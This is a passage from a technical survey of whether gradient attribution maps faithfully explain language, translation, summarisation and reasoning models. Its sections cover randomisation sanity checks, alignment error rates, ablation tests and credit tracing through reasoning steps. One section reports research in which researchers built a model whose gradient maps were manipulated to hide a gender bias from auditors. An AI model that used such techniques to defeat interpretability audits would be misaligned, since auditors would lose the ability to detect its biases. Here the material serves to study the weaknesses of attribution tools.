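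In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that text maps were more sensitive than image maps. They fine-tuned BERT, a Transformer encoder, to classify film reviews and applied the cascading test to Integrated Gradients. The median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero, and the maps already differed once the classification layer had random weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that embeddings have no strong visual pattern that could remain visible in the map, and that adding up a token's coordinates lets positive and negative values cancel. The maps also looked quite different in a label-randomisation check. However, the evidence is thin because the averages cover only ten texts.

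Zafar and colleagues got a less favourable result from four encoders on four datasets. They took the top 25% of tokens in each of two maps and measured the number of tokens in both sets as a percentage of those in either. As a baseline, they also compared two trained models that differed only in the initial weights of their final layers.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
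| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

The top tokens by gradient norm in a trained model overlapped as much with those in a partly random model as with those in a second trained model. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

The two studies probably disagree because they handled signs differently. Zafar and colleagues took the length of each token's vector, which discards signs, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up its coordinates, which keeps them. The extent of randomisation is a less likely cause, since the signed maps changed as soon as the classification layer was randomised. The high overlap is not clearly a failure, because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the encoder, so the gradients still passed through everything the encoder had learned.

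### Noise and leftover structure

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) proved that a map of pure noise does extremely well on the randomisation test. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and independent noise maps don't, so their expected similarity is very low, which counts as a good result. Gradients in deep networks can resemble noise, which improves their results for the wrong reason. Guided backpropagation does badly under randomisation, but when parts of an image were blurred, it tracked the effect on the prediction better than plain gradients, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients did.

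Binder and colleagues also point out that a faithful map should keep some of its structure in the cascading test. If part of the input has no effect on the output of the lower layers, no weights above them can make it matter, so its score should stay low. Skip connections, which carry vectors past a layer unchanged, preserve more of the structure. In an image network with these connections, the logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward part, so changing one layer's weights may leave much of the model's behaviour intact.

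*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends randomising from the bottom up or comparing maps only after full randomisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the cascading test on images but omits SSIM because of the leftover structure.

Hedström and colleagues offer two repairs. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. This narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other repair avoids comparing maps directly and measures how much more disordered the scores become:

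$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the fully randomised model, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. A positive $q$ counts in a method's favour. No method scored best on all the image tasks. This measure could mislead for text. If randomising the model made the map perfectly uniform, all the scores would fall in one bin of the histogram and the entropy would drop to zero. That would count against the method, even though the map had changed completely.

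### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can cause a method to fail the sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The maps from the trained and random networks then look alike, and both look correct.

Their modified test considers several tasks $t$ that could include the same image $x$:

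$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

$S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. In one task, the model had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained model's maps highlighted the relevant object, while the random model's maps covered both. Guided backpropagation passed these tests as well as plain gradients did.

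This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but its maps barely changed for ordinary photographs, so the method still isn't safe to use on them. The evidence also consists of example images judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more modestly that the tests may be too easy to pass to help choose between methods.

### A test on models that plan routes

The closest test on models that build their output step by step comes from delivery planning. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied encoder-decoder models that plan routes for 50 customers. The encoder turns the customers' details into vectors, and the decoder chooses each stop based on the previous ones, much as a language model chooses the next token. The study combined three encoders with two decoders and scored each location by summing the absolute gradients with respect to its features.

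With trained weights, changing the highest-scored location flipped the decoder's choice in 46.3% to 51.8% of steps, depending on the model. Afifi then repeated the procedure with random weights and averaged the results for each encoder:

| Encoder | Flip rate, trained | Flip rate, randomised | Ratio | Fall in log-probability, trained | Fall in log-probability, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
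| Transformer-style | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.7 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph network | 0.49 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph network with mixture of experts | 0.47 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

Afifi concludes that part of the Transformer-style encoder's map comes from its architecture rather than its training. This could not have been seen from the trained models' flip rates alone, because they are almost the same for all three encoders.

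The flip rate of 0.27 may be high for another reason. In the randomised Transformer-style model, changing the top location lowered the log-probability of the chosen stop by only 0.01 on average. If a random model gives many stops almost the same probability, a tiny change is enough to switch its choice, whichever location the map ranks first. Changing a randomly chosen location in both models would test this, but the study did not do this. It also compares only flip rates, not the maps themselves.

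Even copies of the same model trained from different random starts agreed on the highest-scored location only about half the time. A direct comparison of maps from trained and randomised models would need to be judged against that figure, because 50% agreement would mean that randomisation had changed the map no more than retraining does.

### Misleading gradients behind the same predictions

A map can also change almost completely while the predictions stay the same. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to give every label the same output while having a large gradient at chosen tokens, such as the first word. They then added its outputs to those of a fine-tuned BERT model. The combined model's predictions still came from BERT, but most of its gradient came from the small network.

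This is possible because a function can be steep without ever changing much. Take

$$f = x_1 + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000\, x_2)$$

with both inputs at 1. The second input never moves the output more than 0.001 from $x_1$, yet its gradient is −9.5, while the gradient of $x_1$ is 1. Exact Integrated Gradients from zero gives scores of 1 and −0.0003, because the steep rises and falls cancel along the path.

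The combined model's predictions matched the original's on 99% of texts in sentiment analysis and 98% in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The next table gives the percentage of texts in which the first word scored highest. "Gradient" here means the absolute value of input × gradient.

| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, combined | Integrated Gradients, original | Integrated Gradients, combined |
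|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Natural language inference | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.75 | 97.4 | 0.96 | 2.9 |

Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate but still vulnerable. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of texts.

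The training data for the surgeon-or-physician task had a strong gender bias by design. A second version of the small network, which drew the gradient to words such as "the" and "of", hid that bias. The average gradient score of gendered pronouns fell from 15% above that of an ordinary token to 56% below it, so an auditor could have missed the bias.

Switching from logits to log-probabilities does not help here, because Wang and colleagues differentiated the loss, which already depends on log-probabilities. The small network's outputs are nearly equal for real texts but not at nearby artificial points in embedding space, and the gradient depends on those points.

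The combined model would probably pass the weight-randomisation test, because random weights would destroy the learned preference for the first word. Its gradient maps depend on training but are still misleading. Wang and colleagues built this case on purpose, so it does not show how often ordinary training has a similar effect. The manipulation does not affect methods that replace words and measure the change in output.

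### Running the test on a text generator

No published study appears to have run a weight-randomisation test of gradient attributions for text generated by a large language model. Researchers have used randomised language models as controls for other interpretability methods. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined features found by sparse autoencoders, which split internal vectors into simpler parts, in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Automatic scores of how closely written descriptions matched the features were similar for trained and randomised models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different way of finding features and found a clearer difference between trained and randomised models. Of 175 features, it recovered none in randomised Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in a randomised Mistral model. Neither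 result applies to attribution maps, but both show that the control is practical at this scale.

For gradient maps of generated text, the test could run as follows:

1. Let the trained model generate an answer, and keep those tokens fixed.
2. Make several copies of the model with different random weights in every layer.
3. Feed the same prompt and answer to each copy by forced decoding. A randomised copy's own answer would be gibberish and would have a different target score.
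4. Differentiate the same score for the same output token in every model. The log-probability, which Captum uses, is a reasonable choice. Keep the eligible tokens, the reference input and the number of path points the same too.
5. Compare each randomised map with the trained one, with and without signs, and compare the randomised maps with one another.

If the randomised maps resemble one another, the architecture or the input must be responsible, since the models share no weights. Position is a likely cause in decoder-only models. With random weights, attention tends to spread fairly evenly over the available positions, so early tokens can influence more of the later ones. Leaving out the start token and checking whether the remaining similarity follows token order would help test this. Nearly uniform maps also need care, because they look alike before and after randomisation even if their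 rankings are unrelated.

The comparison should cover one output token at a time, because a map of summed log-probabilities could change even if the maps for the individual tokens did not. In the sum, tokens the model predicts confidently get little weight. A randomised model gives every token a probability close to zero, so all of them get almost full weight. In "think outside the box", "think" would fall from two thirds of the total weight to about a quarter.

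The embeddings need a separate check, because input × gradient and Integrated Gradients multiply by them. Running the test once with the trained embeddings and once with random ones shows how much of the similarity comes from the embeddings alone. In models that use the same matrix to look up embeddings and to compute logits, keeping the trained embeddings also keeps a trained output layer.

A prompt with two competing facts could serve as a text version of Yona and Greenfeld's two-object images. For example, it could state that Anna's code is 7 and Ben's code is 4, then ask for Ben's. If a trained model answers correctly, its map should score the 4 higher than the 7, but there is no reason to expect a randomised copy's map to score either one higher. Swapping the order of the two facts would check that the difference does not come from position.

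Label randomisation is harder to apply because a text generator has no separate labels to shuffle. The nearest equivalent is to train a second model on mismatched pairs, such as articles with other articles' summaries. This is feasible for a small translation or summarisation model, but retraining a large language model from scratch for one test would be far too expensive.

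## Results for translation and summarisation models

Translation and summarisation models are small enough that researchers can retrain them and run thousands of altered inputs through them. For translation, people have also marked by hand which source word corresponds to which translated word. Researchers can therefore run tests that are hard to run on a chatbot. The results differ on how good gradient maps are, mainly because the tests measure different things.

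### Word alignment as a yardstick

A word alignment is a set of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. Annotators mark a link as "sure" if it is clear and "possible" if it is debatable. An attribution map becomes an alignment when each output word gets a link to its highest-scoring source word. The usual measure is the alignment error rate. If $A$ is the set of links from the map, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, which include the sure ones, then

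$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose annotators marked ten sure links and two possible ones. A map contains ten links, of which six are sure, one is possible and three are wrong. Its error rate is $1 - (6 + 7)/20$, or 35%.

Ding and colleagues used this measure in 2019 to compare attention with input × gradient smoothed by SmoothGrad. The table gives error rates for translation between English and three languages, with both directions combined.

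| Model | German: attention | German: gradients | French: attention | French: gradients | Romanian: attention | Romanian: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 37.5 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 8.5 | 39.1 | 27.2 |
| Recurrent | 36.9 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 13.8 | 40.9 | 32.0 |
| Transformer | 42.3 | 29.0 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 32.7 |

The gradients did better in every comparison, but without the added noise they would have done worse in all three comparisons for the Transformer. Averaging attention weights over noisy copies in the same way made them worse in eight of the nine cases, so smoothing alone does not explain the improvement.

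Ding and colleagues also give a reason to distrust attention that doesn't depend on error rates. The model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word. If it could continue with either of two words that translate different source words, attention gives the same map for both. A gradient map can differ between the two because it is computed from one word's score.

Ding and colleagues had human alignments for human translations, so they forced the model to produce those translations. They acknowledge that the attribution map may be noisy for a word to which the model assigns low probability. They also tested the model's own translations, but had to use alignments from automatic tools as the reference.

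### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

A low error rate shows that an attribution map is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model used the linked words. For example, the fast-align program learns word correspondences from pairs of translated sentences, without access to the translation model. Yet its error rate from German to English was 28.4, compared with 36.4 for the Transformer's smoothed gradients.

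A faithful attribution map can also have a high error rate when it is compared with annotators' word alignments. A model translating "bank" into French may need the word "river" elsewhere in the sentence to choose "rive" over "banque". A map that gives "river" the highest score for "rive" may then be right about the model, but it counts as an error because annotators link "rive" to "bank". Tuning an attribution method for a low error rate therefore favours maps that match the annotators' links, even if they don't reflect how the model chose the word.

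### Changing the source words ranked highest

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) tested attributions against the model's behaviour. They computed Integrated Gradients for the probability of each output word, using all-zero embeddings as the reference input and 300 points to approximate the integral. They then added up each source word's scores over the whole translation, changed the words with the highest totals, and let the model translate the altered sentence from scratch. They measured the fall in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation.

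In Chinese–English translation with a Transformer, changing the five words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than changing five random words, and by about 1 point more than changing the five words with the most attention. The methods ranked in the same order whether the researchers deleted the words, set their embeddings to zero or swapped them for other words of the same part of speech. Integrated Gradients also ranked first in the other five language directions. Changing randomly chosen nouns, verbs and adjectives was only slightly more harmful than changing random words, so Integrated Gradients did more than pick out content words.

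This is direct evidence that Integrated Gradients maps can beat a random ranking when summed over a whole output. The test was somewhat unfavourable to the method, because the model wrote a new translation each time instead of keeping the prefix fixed. But BLEU measures loss of translation quality, so the test would miss a source word that could change the output a great deal without making it worse.

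He and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients with erasure, which blanks one source word at a time and ranks words by the fall in BLEU. Erasure did better when the test changed a single word, as expected, since it measures exactly that, but Integrated Gradients did better when the test changed two or more. Erasure scores words one at a time, but the effect of removing several together is not the sum of their separate effects, and checking every combination would take too long.

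The scores worked less well in a practical task, when He et al. used them to detect source words that the model had failed to translate. Integrated Gradients was the best of the three methods but still far from reliable. When 5% of the words were flagged, the F1 score (1 is perfect detection) was 0.25 for Integrated Gradients, 0.15 for erasure and 0.06 for attention. Flagging 15% raised it to 0.34, 0.19 and 0.12.

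### Which words of a summary depend on the article

A summarisation model has more freedom than a translation model, which must follow its source closely, and some words in a summary may not depend on the article at all. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) therefore checked whether each output token depended on the article before trying to explain that token. They studied BART, an encoder-decoder model, on XSum, a dataset of very short news summaries.

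For every token that BART generated, its prediction was compared with those of two models that were given only the summary so far. One was the general language model that BART started from, and the other was the finished summariser without the article. The distance between two predictions was the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the vocabulary, and could range from 0 to 2. Predictions counted as a match if the distance was at most 0.5, which means that at most a quarter of the probability had moved to other tokens.

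| General model matches | Summariser without article matches | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 69.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 17.6% |
| Yes | No | 2.5% |
| No | Yes | 2.1% |

The other 8% fell between these groups. Prepositions and determiners made up half of the tokens that both models could predict without the article, but the group also included names, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The 2.1% that only the summariser could predict came largely from phrases it had memorised from its training summaries, many of which contain the words "letters from African journalists".

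The summariser predicts about a fifth of the tokens almost as well without the article. If someone maps a whole summary by rescaling every token's source-only map to the same total and then adding the maps up, as Inseq does by default, these tokens contribute about a fifth of the combined map. Leaving them out first, as Xu and Durrett did, avoids this.

### Showing and hiding parts of the article

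Xu and Durrett measured how well BART could still predict the tokens that depended on the article when the article was altered. They used four tests: showing only the top-ranked tokens, masking those tokens in the full article, showing only the top-ranked sentences, and removing those sentences. The single-word probabilities below show why one test is not enough.

| Token to predict | Top-ranked article word | No article | Only that word | Full article | Article with that word masked |
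|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sadiq | Khan | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| mayoral | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

After "David", the single word "minister" was enough for the model to predict "Cameron". Masking "minister" made no difference, because the article contained other clues. The model could not predict "Sadiq" from "Khan" alone, but it did much worse without it. Both words were good explanations of the predictions, but "minister" would have failed a test that only deletes words, and "Khan" would have failed one that only shows them. For "mayoral", the top-ranked word failed both tests. The attribution map may have ranked the wrong word first, or the model may have needed several words together.

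Integrated Gradients did best overall, and input × gradient came close. The other methods were last-layer attention and occlusion, which masks one token or removes one sentence at a time. There were also two controls, one that chose tokens or sentences at random and one that always chose the beginning of the article. Because Integrated Gradients also did better overall than the positional control, its result means more than a win over random choice alone would.

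Occlusion fell behind as more tokens were removed, much as erasure did in translation. Some predictions depend on two sentences together. For the word "UCI" in a summary about a mountain-bike champion, one sentence of the article gave a probability of 0.09 and another gave 0.16, but the two together gave 0.71. Removing one sentence at a time can underrate such combinations.

The results may slightly overstate how well Integrated Gradients performs. Its reference input was typically an article made up entirely of mask tokens, and one of the tests also replaced words with masks, so both represented missing information in the same way. However, the ranking was similar when the researchers removed whole sentences, which suggests that the masks did not determine it. The same experiment on a chatbot, which has no mask token, would need a different reference input and could give different results.

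### Training a student translator on attribution maps

Nourbakhsh and colleagues took a less direct approach in 2026. They reasoned that if a map captures how a translation model connects source and output, it should help another model to produce the same translation. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Give a trained model, the teacher, a source sentence and its human translation, and compute an attribution map with Inseq. The map has a row for every source token and a column for every token of the translation.
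2. Take the length of each vector of scores and rescale every column to run from 0 to 1.
3. Train a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs, and combine each sentence's map with the attention scores in the student's encoder.
4. Give the student new source sentences together with their maps, and compare its translations with the human ones.

The teachers were Marian-MT, with 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million. The researchers tried adding the map to the attention scores, averaging the two, replacing the scores with the map, and multiplying them. Multiplication worked best and gave these BLEU scores for translation into English:

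| Map | Marian-MT: German | French | Arabic | mBART: German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
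| Encoder-layer gradients | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between noisy copies of the input and randomly chosen reference inputs. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer. The encoder-layer gradient method multiplies the encoder's output vectors by the gradient at those vectors.

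Attention and Value Zeroing helped most; Value Zeroing blanks one token's content at a time. But attention's ranking depended on the operation used to combine the maps. With mBART as the teacher and German as the source, attention maps lowered BLEU under every operation except multiplication. Gradients at the input embeddings helped less, and the three simplest gradient methods performed almost equally.

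The researchers also tried random maps, which lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points. Maps that linked each source word to the output word in the same position lowered it by 3 to 4. The gains from gradient maps therefore reflect information about the sentence pair and not just the effect of adding numbers. These gains were less robust than they appear in the table. When the researchers averaged mBART's German maps with the student's attention, all five methods that use gradients at the embeddings lowered BLEU, by 2.6 to 3.5 points.

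### What the student can read off a map

The experiment's main weakness is that the teacher computed every map from the correct translation, including the maps the student received during testing, so the student could use them as hints about the answer. For example, without a map, the student translated "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" as "I thought it was finished." This is a good translation, but its BLEU score was only 10 because the human translation was "I thought that would be the end of it." With a Value Zeroing map, the student produced "I thought this might be the end of it" and scored 58. The German gives no reason to prefer "the end of it" to "finished", so the student must have got at least part of that wording from the map.

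Nourbakhsh and colleagues openly call the setting an oracle and use the BLEU scores only to compare methods. But the oracle setting still affects that comparison, because the map that reveals the most about the human translation may not be the one that best describes the teacher.

An earlier experiment, in *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), supports this objection. It used simpler maps that kept only the strongest link in each row. It also used maps built without any translation model, by linking every source word to every output word with the same part of speech.

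| Languages | No map | Gradient norm | Attention | Value Zeroing | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Spanish–Italian | 29.1 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| German–English | 16.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| English–Danish | 13.9 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 |

The part-of-speech maps beat all the attribution maps on two of the four language pairs. Part-of-speech maps are made without a teacher model, so they cannot be faithful to one. They do reveal whether each word of the correct translation is a noun, a verb or something else, which evidently helped the student model more on those pairs than information about how a trained model translates.

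Where the map enters the student also makes a large difference. Maps usually did harm in cross-attention, even though a map of source against output would seem to belong there and not in the encoder. Marian-MT's attention maps lowered French–English BLEU by 7.2 points there under multiplication, while Integrated Gradients raised it by 4.7. In the encoder, attention had beaten Integrated Gradients by almost 16 points on the same language pair. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that maps in cross-attention cause errors once the student's translation departs from the human one, because the columns then refer to the wrong words. In the encoder, the map makes information about the whole translation available from the start.

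The researchers also investigated why some maps were more useful. They trained a small Transformer to reconstruct each map from the source and the translation, then measured the share of the top three source tokens per output token that it got right. This share correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97 across methods, so the maps that a Transformer can easily produce were the most helpful. The researchers see this as an explanation of usefulness, but it also supports the suspicion that the test favours attention-like maps. Because attention maps come from a Transformer, another Transformer should find them easy to imitate, whether or not they describe what influenced the output.

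The version of the experiment closest to a test of faithfulness replaced the human translations with those of the teacher, Marian-MT, so the student had to reproduce the teacher's output. The order of the methods stayed much the same. For German, the scores were 54.6 without a map, 67.3 with Integrated Gradients, 70.0 with encoder-layer gradients and 75.4 with attention. Using the teacher's translations removes the mismatch between the teacher and the human translator, but each map still contains information about the text that the student has to produce. A fairer design would withhold the maps during testing, so that the student could benefit only from what it had learned from them in training.

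### Gradients at the encoder's last layer

Encoder-layer gradients beat every method that used gradients at the embeddings, for both teachers and all three languages. If $h_i$ is the vector that leaves the encoder at position $i$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, the score is

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{h_i} f \odot h_i \rVert_2$$

This method uses the same formula as input × gradient but propagates the gradient back only through the decoder, which avoids the noise and saturation that the encoder's layers may add. Its advantage over input × gradient was 3.4 to 4.5 BLEU points with Marian-MT and 4.0 to 5.8 with mBART, whose encoder is twice as deep.

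However, the scores apply to positions inside the network, not to words. Suppose a model translates "The teacher loses her job" into a language with separate words for male and female teachers. The encoder may copy the information that the teacher is a woman from "her" to the position of "teacher", and the decoder may read it there. Encoder-layer gradients would attribute the feminine form to "teacher", even though changing "her" to "his" would change the translation. Gradients at the embeddings can trace the feminine form back to "her", so they are needed to find which part of the source to edit, even if they are noisy.

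### How much cross-attention leaves out

Speech recognition and speech translation offer a separate check on attention, which did so well in the student experiments. Developers often use a speech model's cross-attention to work out when each word was spoken. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared cross-attention with maps made by perturbation. They repeatedly blanked parts of the sound spectrum and measured how much the prediction of each output token changed while the prefix stayed fixed, then did the same with the encoder's output vectors. The models had between 125 and 878 million parameters and handled English and Italian.

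Cross-attention captured about 50% of the relevance of the input and, at best, 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder's outputs. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to mixing in the encoder, which spreads information from each moment of sound over several positions. This mixing also limits what encoder-layer gradients can show about the input. It does not explain why cross-attention still missed at least a quarter of the relevance of the encoder's outputs.

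The percentages come from Pearson correlations between maps, so they measure how closely two maps agree, not how many of the model's decisions attention explains. The perturbation maps are only estimates of what the model used. The study included no gradient maps, so it does not show that gradients would do better. It does show that attention can be a useful guide but a poor substitute for measuring the effect of the input.

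### Why the 2021 and 2026 rankings differ

Xu and Durrett ranked Integrated Gradients and input × gradient above attention for summarisation, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues ranked both well below it for translation. The results vary with the kind of test. Gradient methods did better than attention when researchers altered the source and observed the model being explained, but worse when they gave the attribution map to a different model. The difference in task is unlikely to be the main reason, because a translation study by He and colleagues also found Integrated Gradients better than attention.

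Tests that alter the source depend only on which words rank highest, whereas a student model receives every score, so noise spread over unimportant words can hurt it even if the top of the ranking is right. The sharper maps from attention and Value Zeroing are therefore an advantage with a student model but not in a deletion test.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers computed the maps. Xu and Durrett took attention from the last layer only, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged it over all layers and heads. The 2026 study also discarded the signs of the scores by taking lengths. The 2021 study did not test Value Zeroing or encoder-layer gradients, both of which did well in the 2026 study.

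The two studies agree more closely on how the gradient methods compare with one another. Integrated Gradients beat input × gradient by 1.7 to 2.5 BLEU points with Marian-MT's German and French maps, and the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other in the other four cases. Integrated Gradients took 300 model runs per output word in He and colleagues' experiments, so input × gradient may be more practical for a first look at models of this kind. To settle whether attention or gradients describe these models better, someone could apply Xu and Durrett's four tests to Marian-MT, using all eight of the 2026 maps.

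## Long outputs and credit passed through reasoning steps

Translation and summarisation models usually write a sentence or two directly from the source text, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a one-word answer. An attribution map for that answer tends to assign credit to the reasoning instead of the prompt.

### Direct and indirect influence

Suppose a prompt reads "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and 5 loose pens. How many pens is that?" The model writes "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens", then "12 + 5 = 17", and then answers "17". The "5" in the prompt can influence the final "17" directly, if the model uses the prompt when predicting it, or indirectly, by leading the model to write the first "17", which it then copies.

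Here "5" influences the answer almost entirely through the reasoning. The gradient calculation holds that reasoning fixed, as it did "Paris" in the earlier example, so "5" may score close to zero even though the model would probably have answered "18" if the prompt had contained "6" instead.

### Multiplying maps back to the prompt

One remedy is to compute a map for every generated token and pass the credit back one step at a time. The table gives invented shares of credit for the example.

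| Token explained | "3" | "4" | "5" | Question | "12" | First "17" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | – | – |
| First "17" | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – |
| Final "17" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Final "17", traced to the prompt | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 | – | – |

The final "17" passes 0.90 of its credit to the first "17", which passes 0.50 of its own to "12", which passes 0.40 to "3". Multiplying the three shares gives "3" a score of 0.18. The question receives credit along three routes, for a total of 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.28. Discarding the credit on the reasoning and rescaling the rest would instead have given the question all of the credit and the numbers none.

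*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* turns this into a general method called CAGE. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s credit that goes to the earlier token $j$. The matrix $A$ then contains all routes of one step, $A^2$ all routes of two steps, and so on. The total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends by itself because credit only ever moves to earlier tokens.

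The multiplication assumes that shares are never negative and that each token's shares add up to one, so CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest. Walker and Ewetz found that without these steps, values could grow out of control or cancel as they passed through the graph. But removing negative scores means CAGE cannot show that a word counted against the answer.

It also assumes that influence is linear, so that half of 90% is always 45%, which may not be true. In the example, "5" gets twice the credit of "3", although one more box would add four pens to the total and one more loose pen would add only one.

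Multiplying credit across steps also assumes, less obviously, that the reasons a token was predicted are the reasons it mattered later. The word "make" may receive much of the credit for "12" because it signals that a number comes next. But the following step uses the number's value, so multiplication passes credit for that value on to "make", which had no part in determining it. A contrastive map that compares "12" with another number should reduce this error, since "make" supports both numbers about equally.

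CAGE works with any attribution method. Its benefit with Integrated Gradients depended on the test. Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit.

| Model | Prompt scores only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.160 | 0.151 |
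| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.582 | 0.580 |

With 250 problems per model, each figure has a chance error of about 0.02, so only the first row shows a clear gain. Perturbation, which masks one sentence at a time, gained far more, rising from 0.230 to 0.425 on the largest Qwen3 model. In deletion tests, CAGE improved the Integrated Gradients maps for every model and dataset, though sometimes by less than 0.01.

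### Too many routes or too few

*RIFT* (2026), a paper on tracing influence through attention weights, argues that adding up credit over every route favours early tokens in decoder-only models, because an early token can reach the answer through many parallel routes. Suppose half of the third token's credit goes to each of the two tokens before it, and all of the second token's credit goes to the first. The first two tokens get equal direct shares from the third, but the first token's total over all routes is 1 and the second's is 0.5.

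*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes the opposite error. A method that also sends credit down branches that never reach the answer gives too little credit to important early premises and too much to tokens near the answer that only restate a conclusion. The paper's method keeps only the flow that ends at the answer. Both papers trace attention rather than gradients, but anyone who multiplies gradient maps must also decide which routes to count and how to weight them.

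Following too few routes can also miss important evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reasons about pictures, in which an officer's cap was the decisive evidence. Direct attribution ranked the relevant image patch 164th of 176. Following the single strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to 2nd. The cap had a small influence on each of many reasoning tokens, such as "wearing" and "badge". Across six benchmarks, leaving out the indirect routes raised the average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273 (lower is better). The paper's method, VTrace, is also built on attention.

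### How much credit the reasoning takes

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how written reasoning affects an attribution map. They tested Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on a task from RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-context problems. The model had to follow a value through a chain of variables, and it answered correctly both with and without written reasoning.

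| | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the credit on the input | 19% | 7% |
| Recovery of the key input tokens | 26% | 9% |

The shares come from AttnLRP, the relevance-propagation method with special rules for attention. The recovery rate is the percentage of key tokens that rank among the top 10% of input tokens. The key tokens are known from how the task was built. Because the ranking leaves out generated tokens, the input's smaller share cannot by itself lower the recovery rate, so the ranking itself must have become worse. A random ranking would recover about 10% of the key tokens, so 9% is no better than chance.

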